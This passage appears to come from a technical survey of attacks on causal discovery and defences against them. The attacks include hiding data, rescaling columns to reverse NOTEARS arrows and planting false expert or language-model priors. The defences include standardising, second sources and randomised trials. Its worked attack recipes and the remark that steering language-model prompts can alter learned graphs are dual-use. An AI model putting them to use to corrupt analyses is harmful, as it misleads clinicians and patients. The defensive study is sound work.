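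MissNODAG jointly learns the causal graph and the process that produces gaps in the data. It alternates between estimating the missing values under the current model and fitting a new model to the result. It can handle many cases in which data are missing not at random, but only under two conditions. First, no variable may influence whether its own value is missing. Second, if the value of one variable influences whether another is missing, a gap in the first must not also directly influence whether the second is missing. Sethuraman and colleagues cite a proof that both conditions are necessary for recovering the full distribution of values and gaps from the visible data, so better software could not remove them without some other assumption.

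The headache attack violates the first condition, because whether an answer is missing depends on the answer. Since answers are missing for 20% of patients in both rows, a method that assumes the condition holds treats the gaps as random and wrongly estimates that the drug is harmless. These methods are useful when gaps aren't caused by tampering, and they may make some attacks harder. Koyuncu and colleagues expect the methods to be fairly robust to their attack, but note that the methods' assumptions could limit this robustness.

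### A second source

Data from another supplier can reveal what the first one left out. If the manufacturer has hidden the link between its drug and headaches, about 200 complete records from an independent clinic give the defender an 80% chance of finding it. A false link is harder to refute. The one in the first example has a correlation of only 0.07, and it would take about 1,800 records to have the same chance of detecting a real link that weak.

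The defender should compare the sources before pooling them. In the twins experiment, all four methods estimated that the heavier twin was more likely to die, even though complete records made up half of the pooled data. Counting missing values by supplier would have exposed this attack, because the adversary's records lacked about half of the values in two columns and the others lacked none. An adversary who expects this comparison would have to hide fewer values and accept a smaller effect.

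Using a second source also assumes that the adversary does not control both suppliers and that both describe the same kind of patients. A hospital clinic may see more severe headaches than a family doctor, so the two could disagree about the drug even if neither withheld anything. The defender can reduce this problem by asking both suppliers for data on some of the same patients. Where one supplier has an answer and the other a blank, the defender can look up the missing value and check whether some answers are more likely to be missing.

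## Changing the scale of the data

An adversary who cannot invent or withhold records may still be able to choose the units. Reporting a hormone level in different units removes no data, and every value is still true if the label is correct. The PC algorithm with Fisher's Z test returns the same graph in any units, because correlations do not depend on them. Some newer algorithms can return a different graph. The best known is NOTEARS, which *DAGs with NO TEARS* (Zheng, Aragam and colleagues, 2018) introduced as a way to learn a graph without searching through graphs one by one.

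### How NOTEARS finds a graph

NOTEARS represents a graph as a table W, with one coefficient for every possible arrow in each direction. A coefficient of 0 means that there is no arrow. The algorithm adjusts all the coefficients together to minimise

(1/2n) × (sum of squared prediction errors) + λ × (sum of the sizes of the coefficients)

for n records. The first part is the least-squares loss. It predicts each variable from the variables with arrows into it, and adds up the squared errors over all variables and records. If a variable has no incoming arrows, its whole variance counts as error. The second part is a penalty that favours graphs with fewer arrows, and the analyst chooses its strength λ.

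The lowest loss would usually involve arrows in both directions between the same variables, so the algorithm needs a way to rule out cycles. Zheng and colleagues use the function

h(W) = trace(e^(W∘W)) − d

where d is the number of variables and W∘W is the table with every coefficient squared. On the diagonal, the powers of this table add up all routes that lead from a variable back to itself: the second power covers routes of two arrows, the third power routes of three, and so on. The exponential combines all the powers, and the trace sums the diagonal. Squaring the coefficients stops positive and negative routes from cancelling, so h is 0 exactly when the graph has no cycle. For two variables with a coefficient of 1 in each direction, h is about 1.09. Reducing one coefficient to 0.1 lowers h to 0.01, and removing it lowers h to 0.

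Because h changes smoothly, a standard optimiser can reduce it step by step. NOTEARS minimises the loss plus a penalty on h, increases the penalty, and repeats until h is very close to 0, usually in fewer than ten rounds. It then deletes every arrow whose coefficient is smaller than a threshold. Zheng and colleagues use a threshold of 0.3, which they describe as suboptimal but reasonable across many settings.

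### Why the units decide the direction

Suppose X has variance 1 and Y = X + noise, where the noise also has variance 1, so Y has variance 2. The table gives the loss for each direction, leaving out the penalty and the factor of ½. In each sum, the first number is the variance of the cause and the second is the error left after predicting the effect.

| | X → Y | Y → X |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 1 + 1 = 2.0 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 |
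| Y halved | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

Halving Y reverses the arrow, although the correlation stays at 0.71. In general, the loss for Y → X exceeds the loss for X → Y by r² × (variance of Y − variance of X), where r is the correlation. With two variables, the arrow with the lower loss therefore points from the variable with the smaller variance to the one with the larger variance.

This is the right answer if all the noise terms have the same variance. When each variable is predicted from all earlier ones, the product of the remaining error variances is the same for every order of the variables. In the original units above, it is 1 × 1 for one direction and 2 × 0.5 for the other. Positive numbers with a given product have the smallest sum when they are equal, as the variances are in the true order, so that order has the lowest loss. An analyst might defend assuming equal noise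 variances for ten identical temperature sensors, but hardly for a dose, a hormone level and a blood pressure.

Whether an arrow passes the threshold also depends on the units. Suppose X and Y have a correlation of 0.2 and standard deviations of 1 and 2. The coefficient of X → Y is 0.4, so NOTEARS keeps the arrow. If someone halves every Y value, the coefficient becomes 0.2 in either direction and NOTEARS drops the arrow.

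Rescaling can also create an arrow between two unrelated variables. With 1,000 records, their sample correlation is typically about 0.03 in size, by chance. If both have a standard deviation of 1 and someone converts one of them from metres to centimetres, the coefficient for predicting it from the other grows a hundredfold. Without a penalty, that coefficient exceeds 0.3 in about 92% of samples.

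### Attacks on three variables

Seng, Zečević and colleagues (2022), in *Tearing Apart NOTEARS*, turned this weakness into an attack. The adversary picks a target graph and rescales the columns so that every variable has a larger variance than its direct causes in that graph. The researchers simulated 10,000 records at a time from three-variable graphs with linear relations and normal noise, and ran the original NOTEARS program. Every attack in the table succeeded when the adversary controlled all three columns.

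| True graph | Graph after the attack | Variances needed | Can independence tests expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → b → c | a ← b ← c | a > b > c | No |
| a → b → c | a ← b → c | b smallest | No |
| a → b → c | a → b ← c, with a and c joined | b largest | Yes |
| a ← b → c | a → b → c | a < b < c | No |
| a ← b → c | a → b ← c, with a and c joined | b largest | Yes |
| a → b ← c | a → b → c, with a and c joined | a < b < c | Yes |
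| a → b ← c | a ← b → c, with a and c joined | b smallest | Yes |

Chains and forks imply the same conditional independencies, so no independence test can detect a change from one to the other. In the other four attacks, NOTEARS adds an extra arrow to fit a dependence that the rest of the target graph does not explain.

That extra arrow also makes these four attacks harder to detect. The resulting model joins every pair of the three variables, so an ordinary recheck has nothing to test. The defender instead has to look for a set of variables that separates a joined pair.

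Only the ratios between the variances matter, so an adversary who controls two of the three columns can do as much as one who controls all of them. An adversary who controls only the middle column can turn a chain into a fork or a collider. Controlling only an outer column is less useful for reversing a whole chain. Rescaling an outer column reversed the chain in 35% of trials when the adversary doubled the column and the analyst used no penalty, in 10% with a factor of 10 and λ = 0.1, and in none with λ = 1.

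The same method works on the drug example, X → M → Y ← Z, where the drug (X) raises a hormone (M), and the hormone and salt (Z) raise blood pressure (Y). All the noise terms have variance 1, so the true graph has the lowest loss. If someone halves the hormone column, the hormone's variance falls from 1.25 to 0.31, below that of the drug dose. Without a penalty, X ← M → Y ← Z then has the lowest loss. This graph omits the drug's effect on blood pressure, but it is equivalent to the true graph, so no independence test can tell them apart. Shrinking the column by 11% would be enough to give the wrong graph the lowest loss.

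If the adversary instead multiplies the hormone column by 6 and doubles the pressure column, the graph with the lowest loss is the five-arrow graph described earlier, in which extra arrows hide the reversal of M → Y. The adversary no longer needs write access to the stored graph, because the algorithm produces the false arrows from correct measurements.

### Larger graphs

*Learning Large DAGs Is Harder Than You Think* (Seng, Zečević and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiments to chains, forks and colliders of ten variables. Seng, Zečević and colleagues also attacked DAG-GNN and GraN-DAG, two methods that use neural networks to learn nonlinear relations. When the adversary controlled all columns, NOTEARS and both neural methods returned the expected graph every time.

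Rescaling a single column was often enough, provided the variable had at least two neighbours in the true graph. For example, multiplying the sixth variable of a ten-variable chain by 12 made NOTEARS infer that it was a collider. These single-column attacks succeeded in all trials against these three methods.

In 20 random graphs of ten variables, Seng and colleagues chose a group of three variables and rescaled either one of them or all three. The chosen group changed as intended in every case, but distant parts of the graph often changed too. Results were similar on real data from the protein network used in earlier sections. These side effects make a precise attack harder and leave more wrong arrows for a defender to find.

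Greedy equivalence search (GES) was more robust. Rescaling changed the independences implied by its output in about 20% of cases with the random graphs. Seng and colleagues argue that its usual score, the Bayesian information criterion, has the same weakness as least squares, but the proof in their supplementary material treats the noise variances as fixed. If these variances are estimated from normally distributed data, the score depends on the product of the remaining errors instead of their sum. In the example with X and Y, that product is 1 for both directions in the original units and 0.25 for both after halving Y. The score then favors neither direction, whatever the units.

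### How simulations give away the causal order

NOTEARS first attracted attention because it seemed to find the direction of arrows in linear, normally distributed data, which earlier theory had shown to be impossible in general. Seng and colleagues credit Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) with explaining this result. In typical simulations, each variable inherits variance from its causes and adds its own noise, so variance tends to grow along the arrows. An algorithm that orders variables by variance will therefore often recover the causal order.

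Reisach and colleagues measure this with varsortability, the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with smaller variance to one with larger variance, with ties counting as half. In the drug graph, all four paths lead to a larger variance, so varsortability is 1. After the values in the hormone column are halved, the path from dose to hormone leads to a smaller variance, and varsortability drops to 0.75.

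The pattern can be strong in simulated data. Zheng and colleagues drew coefficients between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value and used noise of equal variance. In a chain where every squared coefficient equals the average of 1.75, the variance grows from 1 for the first variable to about 358 for the tenth. Anyone could then recover the causal order by sorting the columns by variance, without examining the relations between them.

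The advantage disappeared on real data. Zheng and colleagues compared NOTEARS with a fast version of GES on the protein network, using an experts' graph with 20 arrows as the reference. Both methods returned graphs that needed 22 additions, deletions or reversals to match it. By that measure, a graph with no arrows would have done better, because it needs only 20 additions.

### Standardising the data

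The obvious defence is to subtract each column's mean and divide by its standard deviation before learning. This undoes any multiplication by a positive constant, so the algorithm receives the same numbers whether or not someone changed the units. The loss then depends only on the correlations, so an adversary has to alter them to change the graph, and independence tests might detect that.

However, standardising does not reveal the true direction. In the example with X and Y, both directions have a loss of 1.5 after standardising, so an arbitrary detail such as the starting values may decide which arrow the software returns. The defender should treat such an arrow as a line with no direction, by replacing the learned graph with its class of equivalent graphs.

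Standardising can also introduce mistakes that the original units would avoid. In the drug example, the true graph has a loss of 3.44 on standardised data, but a graph that makes salt intake an effect of the hormone and blood pressure has a loss of 3.40. The graph learned without a penalty, after the threshold has removed the weakest arrow, joins the variables in the order X, M, Y, Z, with an arrow from blood pressure to salt. Anyone who trusts it will expect a low-salt diet to leave blood pressure unchanged. An independence test can detect this mistake, unlike the attack on the hormone column, because the graph falsely implies that hormone and salt are independent given blood pressure.

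If the assumption of equal noise is credible in the original units, protecting those units is better than discarding them. The organisation can sign the unit of each column along with the data, and compare the columns' standard deviations with those in reference data. For normally distributed values and a large training file, about 315 reference records give an 80% chance of detecting the 11% reduction in the hormone column, and about a dozen would be enough to detect that its values had been halved. Neither check would stop an insider who openly proposes a change of units and labels it correctly, so changes of unit need the same approval as changes to the algorithm.

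Several proposals change the learning method itself. Seng and colleagues suggest standardising the data and omitting the variance of variables without causes from the loss. This requires knowing which variables have no causes, so it works for GES but not for methods like NOTEARS, where nearly every coefficient is non-zero early in the search. As written, the formula also gives a graph with no arrows a loss of 0, which no other graph can beat, so something else would have to make the algorithm add arrows.

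*Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) keeps the continuous search but aims for the class of graphs that represent the data with the fewest arrows, because observational data cannot single out the true graph. It also replaces the usual penalty, which depends on the size of the coefficients and therefore on the variables' units, with one that comes closer to counting arrows. *dotears* (2023) instead uses interventions to estimate how much noise each variable has, and its simulations show that differences in noise strongly influence the graphs that earlier methods learn.

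### Recent benchmarks and pretrained models

The problem persists in newer methods of the same family. In *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, Yi, He and colleagues (2025) ran more than 70,000 experiments with twelve algorithms on data that violated the algorithms' assumptions in eight ways, including hidden common causes, measurement error and missing values. They report that methods based on continuous optimisation performed well in all the common difficult scenarios except changes of scale, which they tested by standardising the data.

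That result may overstate how well the methods perform. The linear simulations use the same range of coefficients as those of Zheng and colleagues, and only one of the eight scenarios standardises the data. In most of the others, variance could still reveal much of the causal order. Values were also missing completely at random, so the study does not cover deliberate gaps like those in the previous section.

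Standardising a benchmark removes the differences in variance but not every clue to the causal order. In the ten-variable chain above, the correlation between neighbours rises from 0.80 at the start to 0.999 at the end, because each successive variable's own noise makes up a smaller share of its variance. Standardising does not change correlations, so an algorithm tuned on such chains could still use this pattern to guess which end comes first.

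This matters for pretrained causal discovery models, which learn from large numbers of simulated datasets and then produce a graph for new data in one step. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *CausalArena* that a model may score well on a benchmark partly because the test resembles its training simulations. Their benchmark contains 1,000 conventional simulations, 100 models of real-world processes and 100 based on scientific formulas, plus some real datasets. The ranking of methods changed substantially between these groups, so success on simulations is weak evidence that a model will find the right arrows in a hospital's records.

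*FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes a pretrained model that standardises each variable before its neural network processes the values. But the model also uses statistics about pairs of variables, calculated from the raw data. Some statistics, such as covariances, depend on the variables' units, unlike correlations, so standardising one input does not guarantee that the whole model is unaffected by scale. Blöbaum and colleagues acknowledge that pretrained models face the same limits as other methods in identifying causal directions from observational data, and that the training simulations act as prior assumptions about the answer.

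A defender can test any of these methods by multiplying each column by a random positive factor, running the method again and comparing the graphs. If an arrow changes direction, its direction depends on the units and needs support from other evidence. If the method has random steps, the defender should fix the random seed or average several runs, so that random variation is not mistaken for sensitivity to scale. An adversary can privately run the same test on a public model such as FoundCause to look for a change of units that produces the graph they want.

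## False prior knowledge

Standardising the columns stops an adversary from reversing arrows by changing the units, but it does not determine the direction of every arrow. Analysts often settle the remaining directions with prior knowledge, meaning claims about the graph that come from outside the data. Human experts have traditionally supplied these claims, and language models now supply some of them. An adversary who can edit the claims can change the learned graph without altering the data.

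### How learners use outside claims

The table gives an example of each common kind of false claim about the drug graph X → M → Y ← Z, where X is dose, M is hormone, Y is blood pressure and Z is salt.

| Kind of claim | False example | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|---|
| Required arrow | Salt affects the hormone | Keeps Z → M, whatever the tests show |
| Forbidden arrow | The hormone does not affect blood pressure | Never considers M → Y |
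| Ordering | The hormone comes before the dose | Rules out X → M |
| Probability | The hormone affects the dose, with 90% confidence | Makes M → X easier to include |

The first three are hard constraints, which the algorithm always satisfies. An ordering can do the most damage, because ordering 20 variables rules out 190 arrows at once.

One false constraint can also cause mistakes elsewhere in the graph. Suppose the adversary forbids any arrow between the hormone and blood pressure, and the analyst runs NOTEARS in the original units without a penalty. The best remaining graph predicts blood pressure from salt and the dose, with a coefficient of 0.25 for the dose. NOTEARS then deletes the arrow from the dose to blood pressure because its coefficient is below the usual threshold of 0.3. Only X → M and Z → Y remain, so the graph predicts that the drug has no effect on blood pressure.

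Hard constraints are tempting because accurate ones help a great deal, but inaccurate ones can be much worse than none. In *PRCD-MAP*, Shan and Zhou (2026) ran NOTEARS with constraints from simulated experts on graphs of 20 variables. When the expert judged 90% of the possible arrows correctly, the learned graph was on average 3 additions, deletions or reversals away from the true one, compared with 31 without constraints. When the expert judged only 40% correctly, the average was 159.

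### Language models as experts

Specifying constraints by hand becomes impractical for large graphs, which is one reason people use language models to propose arrows based on variable names and training data. But *From Guess2Graph* (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that these models often return invalid graphs, change their answers when the prompt changes, do poorly on unfamiliar subjects and report confidence that doesn't match their accuracy.

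The choice of prompt and model can matter more than whether the analyst uses a language model at all. Shan and Zhou obtained five sets of claims from three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), using different instructions for each set. On air-quality data with 36 variables, their method scored 0.626 with no claims and between 0.614 and 0.767 with them, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At least one set therefore lowered the score, although Shan and Zhou state that all five improved it. An adversary who controls only the instructions, or the column descriptions in the prompt, might therefore be able to change the graph considerably.

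### Learning how far to trust a claim

Shan and Zhou designed PRCD-MAP to use claims without having to obey them. The expert gives each possible arrow a probability p, which the method converts into an adjusted probability q:

q / (1 − q) = (p / (1 − p))^τ

The exponent τ is the trust parameter and ranges from 0.001 to 2. When τ is near 0, q is close to 0.5 whatever the expert claimed. At τ = 1, q equals p, and above 1 the method treats the claim as more certain than the expert did. For example, a claim of 90% becomes 75% at τ = 0.5 and 98.8% at τ = 2.

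The method standardises the columns and then chooses the coefficients w that minimise

prediction error + λ₁ × Σ (1.5 − q)|w| + (λ₂/2) × Σ (1.001 − q)w²

among graphs without cycles. The sums run over all possible arrows, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. (Shan and Zhou developed the method mainly for time series, where the first penalty depends on q only for arrows within a single time step.) A claimed arrow costs less to include, but q is always below 1, so a claim can at most halve the first penalty compared with q = 0.5. No claim can force an arrow into the graph. In the theory, both penalties also weaken as data accumulate, so strong evidence eventually outweighs a false claim.

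PRCD-MAP learns τ from the data. It fits the coefficients, raises the trust if the claimed arrows tend to have large coefficients and lowers it otherwise, then refits the coefficients. A small neural network can also give each arrow its own trust level, based partly on how well the claims about neighbouring arrows match the data.

Shan and Zhou prove that the method's trust in the claims falls to its minimum, on average, if the claims are no better than coin tosses. They also prove that, averaged over randomly generated sets of claims, the method's prediction error is higher than if it ignored the claims by at most an amount proportional to 1/T, where T is the number of time points. A guarantee averaged over random claims offers little protection against an adversary, who needs only one set of claims that misleads the method.

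Trust can also be high when the data are weak. On monthly electricity data for 37 industrial sectors, τ reached its maximum in all five runs. Shan and Zhou consider this appropriate because so few records contain little information about the graph. But the result suggests that an adversary might increase the influence of false claims by withholding records.

### Random and worst-case errors

Shan and Zhou measure accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). If all possible arrows are ranked by the size of their coefficients, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true arrow ranks above a randomly chosen false one.

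The experiments used simulated time series with 20 variables and introduced three kinds of error into the claims. Random errors affect each claim independently. Systematic errors all go in the same direction, such as claiming too many arrows. Errors labelled adversarial put the claims as far from the truth as the chosen level of accuracy allows. The table shows the average AUROC.

| Claims that are correct | Kind of error | 50 time points | 100 | 200 | 500 |
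|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Adversarial | 0.644 | 0.666 | 0.744 | 0.828 |
| 40% | Random | 0.607 | 0.657 | 0.712 | 0.834 |
| 60% | Adversarial | 0.663 | 0.717 | 0.788 | 0.882 |
| 60% | Random | 0.653 | 0.698 | 0.758 | 0.869 |
| 90% | Adversarial | 0.778 | 0.827 | 0.886 | 0.944 |
| 90% | Random | 0.765 | 0.812 | 0.870 | 0.951 |
| 90% | Systematic | 0.678 | 0.737 | 0.799 | 0.896 |

The adversarial errors were milder than random ones in 10 of the 12 settings, so they can hardly be the worst case. They were also simulated, not chosen by an adversary who studies the method and adapts to it. When 90% of the claims were correct, the AUROC was 0.055 to 0.087 lower with systematic errors than with random ones. Shan and Zhou state that the kinds of error never differ by more than 0.05, but their own figures show these larger differences.

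In another of their experiments, ignoring the claims gave a better AUROC than learned trust when only 40% of the claims were correct. The difference was about 0.04 to 0.06 at every length from 20 to 500 time points. Learned trust still did better than accepting the claims at face value.

A targeted attack would barely change these averages. Twenty variables have 380 possible arrows between them, so a list with one false claim is still 99.7% correct. If about 30 of the arrows are real, moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUROC by 1/30, or about 0.03. The scores under adversarial errors often varied by more than that between runs.

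### Testing the claims first

*Robust Causal Discovery under Imperfect Structural Constraints* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents RoaDs, a method that checks each claim against the data before using it. RoaDs treats every arrow the claims mention as a candidate, including the forbidden ones, and predicts each variable from its candidate causes. A coefficient near 0 counts against an arrow. RoaDs then searches for a graph that fits both the data and the checked claims, and stops when it can no longer improve both fits at once.

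With enough data, the method recovers the true graph if the claims meet two conditions. Every false cause on the list must be independent of its supposed effect, given the true causes on the list. True causes missing from the list must be unrelated to those on it. Wang and colleagues concede that checking these conditions is often intractable, because it requires fairly accurate knowledge of the true graph.

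An adversary can break the first condition by leaving out a true claim. Suppose the list contains the false arrow X → Y, from the dose directly to blood pressure. If the list also contains M → Y, the regression gives the dose a coefficient of 0, which exposes the false claim. If the adversary removes M → Y, the coefficient is 0.25 and the false claim passes the check.

Wang and colleagues tested RoaDs on simulated graphs with 20 variables and 40 arrows, using 40 records and 24 claims, about 30% of them wrong. With normally distributed noise of equal strength, the learned graphs needed 11.4 corrections on average. Graphs from the same kind of learner without claims needed 12.1, and those from a method that imposed the claims as hard constraints needed 13.2. For other noise and graph types, graphs learned with RoaDs needed up to about six fewer corrections than those learned without claims.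 The wrong claims were again random, so these results show how the method performs when errors are accidental.

### Letting an expert choose only the order of the tests

Guess2Graph gives the expert much less power. The expert's graph determines the order in which the PC algorithm runs its independence tests, but PC deletes lines based only on the test results. PC starts with the lines the expert believes are false. Deleting a false line early leaves its variables with fewer neighbours, so PC runs fewer tests on the true lines.

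Fewer tests mean fewer chances to delete a true line by mistake. If one end of a true line has three surplus neighbours, PC may test the line with eight different conditioning sets. If each test has a 5% chance of missing the dependence and the errors are independent, PC keeps the line after all eight tests with a probability of 0.95⁸, or about 66%. With no surplus neighbours, PC runs a single test and keeps the line with a probability of 95%.

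Even if the expert is wrong, PC recovers the correct class of equivalent graphs with enough data, as long as faithfulness holds and there are no hidden common causes. Hiremath and colleagues argue that existing methods that impose expert claims as hard or soft constraints lack this guarantee, because misleading claims can cause errors that no amount of data removes.

The guarantee for small samples is weaker. Hiremath and colleagues also redesigned PC to benefit more from good guesses, and report gains of up to 30% with accurate experts. They prove that a guess improves this version on average if the expert is better than random, but an adversary has no reason to be. PC kept different lines in the yeast data when only the order of the variables changed, so an adversary who controls the order of the tests may be able to influence which mistakes it makes. Even then, PC deletes a line only when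 a test on the real data finds an independence.

### A false claim about direction

Data cannot correct some false priors, as in the example of the drug dose (X) and the hormone (M). The true graph is X → M, with a correlation of 0.45, and both variables are normally distributed. An adversary assigns a prior probability of 90% to the false arrow M → X and 10% to the true arrow.

After the variables are standardised, either arrow has a coefficient of 0.45 and gives the same total squared error. PRCD-MAP gives very large errors less weight than squaring would, but this favours neither direction. At τ = 1, the method multiplies the first penalty by 0.6 for the false arrow and by 1.4 for the true one. The second penalty also favours the false arrow, so the method selects it. Collecting more records does not help, because both directions still fit equally well.

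Learning the trust value makes the error worse. PRCD-MAP compares the claims with the fitted graph, which now contains M → X, and they agree. With the default settings and one trust value for both claims, its formula sets τ to about 1.4, which raises the false claim from 90% to about 95%. A true claim of the same strength would get the same trust. The guarantee about prediction error doesn't prevent this, since the reversed arrow predicts as well as the true one.

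Shan and Zhou recognise that a prior could appear trustworthy merely because it shaped the fitted graph. To test for this, they split the data, fitted the graph on the first half and used the second half to learn the trust values. These values changed by at most 0.04 on average. But the direction of X → M is equally undetermined in both halves, so splitting the data would not expose the false claim.

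The false arrow also passes RoaDs's check, because predicting the dose from the hormone gives a coefficient of 0.4. Guess2Graph avoids the mistake because PC finds that the two variables are dependent and returns a line without an arrowhead, whatever the expert guessed. But the analyst still does not know whether the drug affects the hormone or the hormone affects the dose.

Data can overrule other false claims. Forbidding the arrow from salt to blood pressure implies a false independence, which a test can reject with enough records. Requiring an arrow from salt to the hormone implies no false independence, but a learner that is free to drop the arrow can do so because the two variables are unrelated. A claim that only chooses between equivalent graphs does not conflict with the data, and analysts need prior knowledge most for making that choice.

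A single claim of this kind can determine the direction of many arrows. PC leaves all nine lines of a ten-variable chain undirected. Adding a true claim that the first variable causes the second directs the other eight lines correctly. A false claim that the tenth causes the ninth reverses the whole chain, because any other set of directions would create a collider that the tests ruled out.

If the analyst can justify stronger assumptions, such as noise that is not normally distributed, the data can determine an arrow's direction and override the claim about it. Otherwise, the defender can run the algorithm with and without the claims. Any arrow that gets a direction only when the claims are included depends on them, so the defender should find out who made them and look for separate evidence, preferably from an experiment.

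## Using interventions and outlier events to check direction

An experiment can settle a causal direction that the existing records can't. In the drug example, the data fit X → M and M → X equally well, where X is the dose and M is the hormone. If the defender assigns each patient's dose at random, nothing else influences the dose, so any arrow into X no longer applies. Patients with higher doses will still have higher hormone levels if the drug affects the hormone, but the two will be unrelated if the hormone only influenced the dose.

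The false graph M → X therefore implies a new independence during the experiment, X ⊥ M, which an ordinary test can reject. If the lottery gives doses a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.45 and Fisher's Z test needs about 37 patients for 80% power. Randomising the hormone instead would be a weaker test of the false graph, because the graph would then imply a dependence, and failing to find one in a small sample is weak evidence against it.

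One experiment can check the direction of many arrows. In the ten-variable chain from the previous section, a single false claim reversed all nine arrows. Randomising the first variable exposes the mistake, because no other variable should respond if the reversed chain is correct. If the second variable does respond, that establishes the direction of the first arrow and therefore of the other eight, just as a true claim about the first arrow would.

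### A common cause missing from the graph

Randomisation can also reveal a hidden common cause. Take a different drug (X), which lowers a hormone (M). Doctors give more of it to patients with severe illness (U), and severe illness raises the hormone:

X = U + noise, M = −0.3X + U + noise

U and the two noise terms are independent, and each has variance 1. Suppose an adversary deletes U from the graph. This is one of the edits that no independence test on the records can detect.

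In the records, X has a variance of 2 and a covariance with M of −0.3 × 2 + 1 = 0.4, so the slope of M on X is 0.4/2 = +0.2. Anyone who trusts the altered graph will expect an extra unit of the drug to raise the hormone by 0.2, but the drug actually lowers the hormone by 0.3. If the dose is randomized, X no longer depends on U and the slope is −0.3.

The number of patients needed to detect the gap between the two slopes with 80% power is approximately

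n = 7.85 × V / (s² × gap²)

where V is the variance in the hormone that the dose does not explain and s² is the variance of the randomised doses. Here V is 2, because severity and noise each contribute 1. With s² = 1 and a gap of 0.5, the defender needs about 63 patients. A gap a tenth as large needs about 6,300. For the first drug, where deleting the common cause changed the estimated effect on the hormone from 0.5 to 0.7, the figure is about 245.

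The range of doses matters as much as the size of the gap. A trial that gives half its patients one unit and the other half none has a dose variance of only 0.25, which raises the number of patients needed from 63 to about 250.

The formula also treats the slope in the records as exact. With 1,000 records, that slope has a standard error of about 0.03, which hardly matters for a gap of 0.5. But that error is large enough that even an infinitely large trial would miss a gap of 0.05 more often than not.

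Rovai (2026) found in *Who Verifies the Graph?* that decisions certified from a wrong stored graph looked valid until someone compared them with randomised samples.

### Comparing observational studies with trials

Medical researchers use the same comparison to check observational studies, which record treatments that patients and doctors chose. But trials often cover only some of the relevant patients. For instance, a 2015 trial tested the cancer drug carfilzomib on people whose multiple myeloma had returned or resisted treatment. Until 2020, no trial had covered newly diagnosed patients, and different analyses of the same observational data reached opposite conclusions about them.

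Hussain, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Falsification before Extrapolation in Causal Effect Estimation*, use the patients whom a trial does cover to test estimates for those it does not. For each group of patients in both datasets, they compute

(observational estimate − trial estimate) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two estimates. They reject an observational estimate if this figure is too large in any group, after a Bonferroni correction. For the patients outside the trial, they then report a range wide enough to include the confidence intervals of all the estimates that survived.

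The competing estimates can come from different causal graphs. In one example, the first graph has a hidden common cause of the treatment and the outcome, while the second has a hidden common cause of an intermediate variable and the outcome. The graphs require different formulas for the treatment's effect. These formulas usually give different estimates from the same records, and when they do, a large enough trial can reject at least one of the graphs.

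Hussain and colleagues tested the method on the Women's Health Initiative, which ran a trial and an observational study of hormone therapy side by side. They hid the trial's results for some groups of women and added deliberately biased versions of the observational data. Over 1,184 tasks, the method kept the unmodified study 99% of the time. Its ranges averaged 8 percentage points wide, compared with 42 for a method that rejected nothing. However, only 45% of the ranges contained the trial's estimate for the hidden group. A version that always used the unmodified study did no better, at 44%. Uncertainty in the trial's estimates explains some of the misses, but the result gives little reason to rely on these ranges without a trial.

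Comparing a few groups can miss a bias that falls elsewhere. If a study overstates a drug's benefit for older patients and understates it for younger ones, the errors may cancel in the average. Hussain, Shih and colleagues (2023), in *Falsification of Internal and External Validity in Observational Studies*, designed a test that needs no groups chosen in advance. For each record i, they calculate a difference ψᵢ between an observational and a trial-based measure of the treatment's effect. If the study is sound and the treatment works the same way in both datasets, ψ averages 0 among patients of every kind. The test averages

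ψᵢ × k(xᵢ, xⱼ) × ψⱼ

over all pairs of records, where k is larger for patients with similar characteristics. A bias that is positive among older patients and negative among younger ones makes this product positive on average within both groups, so it no longer cancels. The method also shows which kinds of patient the two sources disagree about.

A biased observational study was simulated by dropping from the Women's Health Initiative data some women who had neither taken hormones nor experienced any of the outcomes (illness or death) under study. This makes hormone therapy look safer than it is, and an adversary could create the same bias by withholding true records. The table shows how often three tests rejected the observational study.

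| Share of these women dropped | Test across all kinds of patient | Average effect only | Groups chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29% | 32% | 17% |
| 5% | 67% | 58% | 40% |
| 10% | 94% | 88% | 67% |
| 15% | 100% | 98% | 91% |

In the first row, the tests often rejected the study before anyone had removed a record, which is a problem for a defender. The original study may have been biased, or its participants may have responded differently from those in the trial. Hussain and colleagues point out that a rejection does not show which assumption failed.

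### Allowing for some bias

Almost every observational study has some hidden confounding, meaning bias from hidden common causes of the treatment and the outcome. A test for any bias will therefore reject nearly every study if the samples are large enough. In *Hidden yet quantifiable*, De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023) instead ask how strong the confounding must be. They measure this with a number Γ, which limits how much the hidden variables can change a patient's odds of treatment. At Γ = 1 the hidden variables make no difference to the odds, and at Γ = 2 they can at most double or halve them.

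For each value of Γ, the observational data allow a range of possible effects. The method raises Γ from 1 until this range is compatible with the trial. This final Γ is a lower bound on the true strength of the confounding. The researchers then compare it with a critical value, the smallest Γ at which the treatment might have no effect, and flag the study if the lower bound is higher.

They also used the Women's Health Initiative. Its observational study had suggested that hormone therapy protects against heart disease and stroke, but its trial suggested that the therapy raises the risk of both. Later work traced much of the conflict to differences in how long women had already been taking hormones.

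| Outcome | Women included | Critical value | Lower bound | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | No previous users | 1.017 | 1.009 | No |
| Heart disease | Up to 20 years of use | 1.164 | 1.224 | Yes |
| Stroke | No previous users | 1.017 | 1.052 | Yes |
| Stroke | Up to 20 years of use | 1.172 | 1.207 | Yes |

A test for any confounding flagged all four. The results in the table match what epidemiologists now believe, including that the stroke data contain further hidden causes, but the margins are narrow. In the table, heart disease among women without previous use was only 0.008 away from being flagged.

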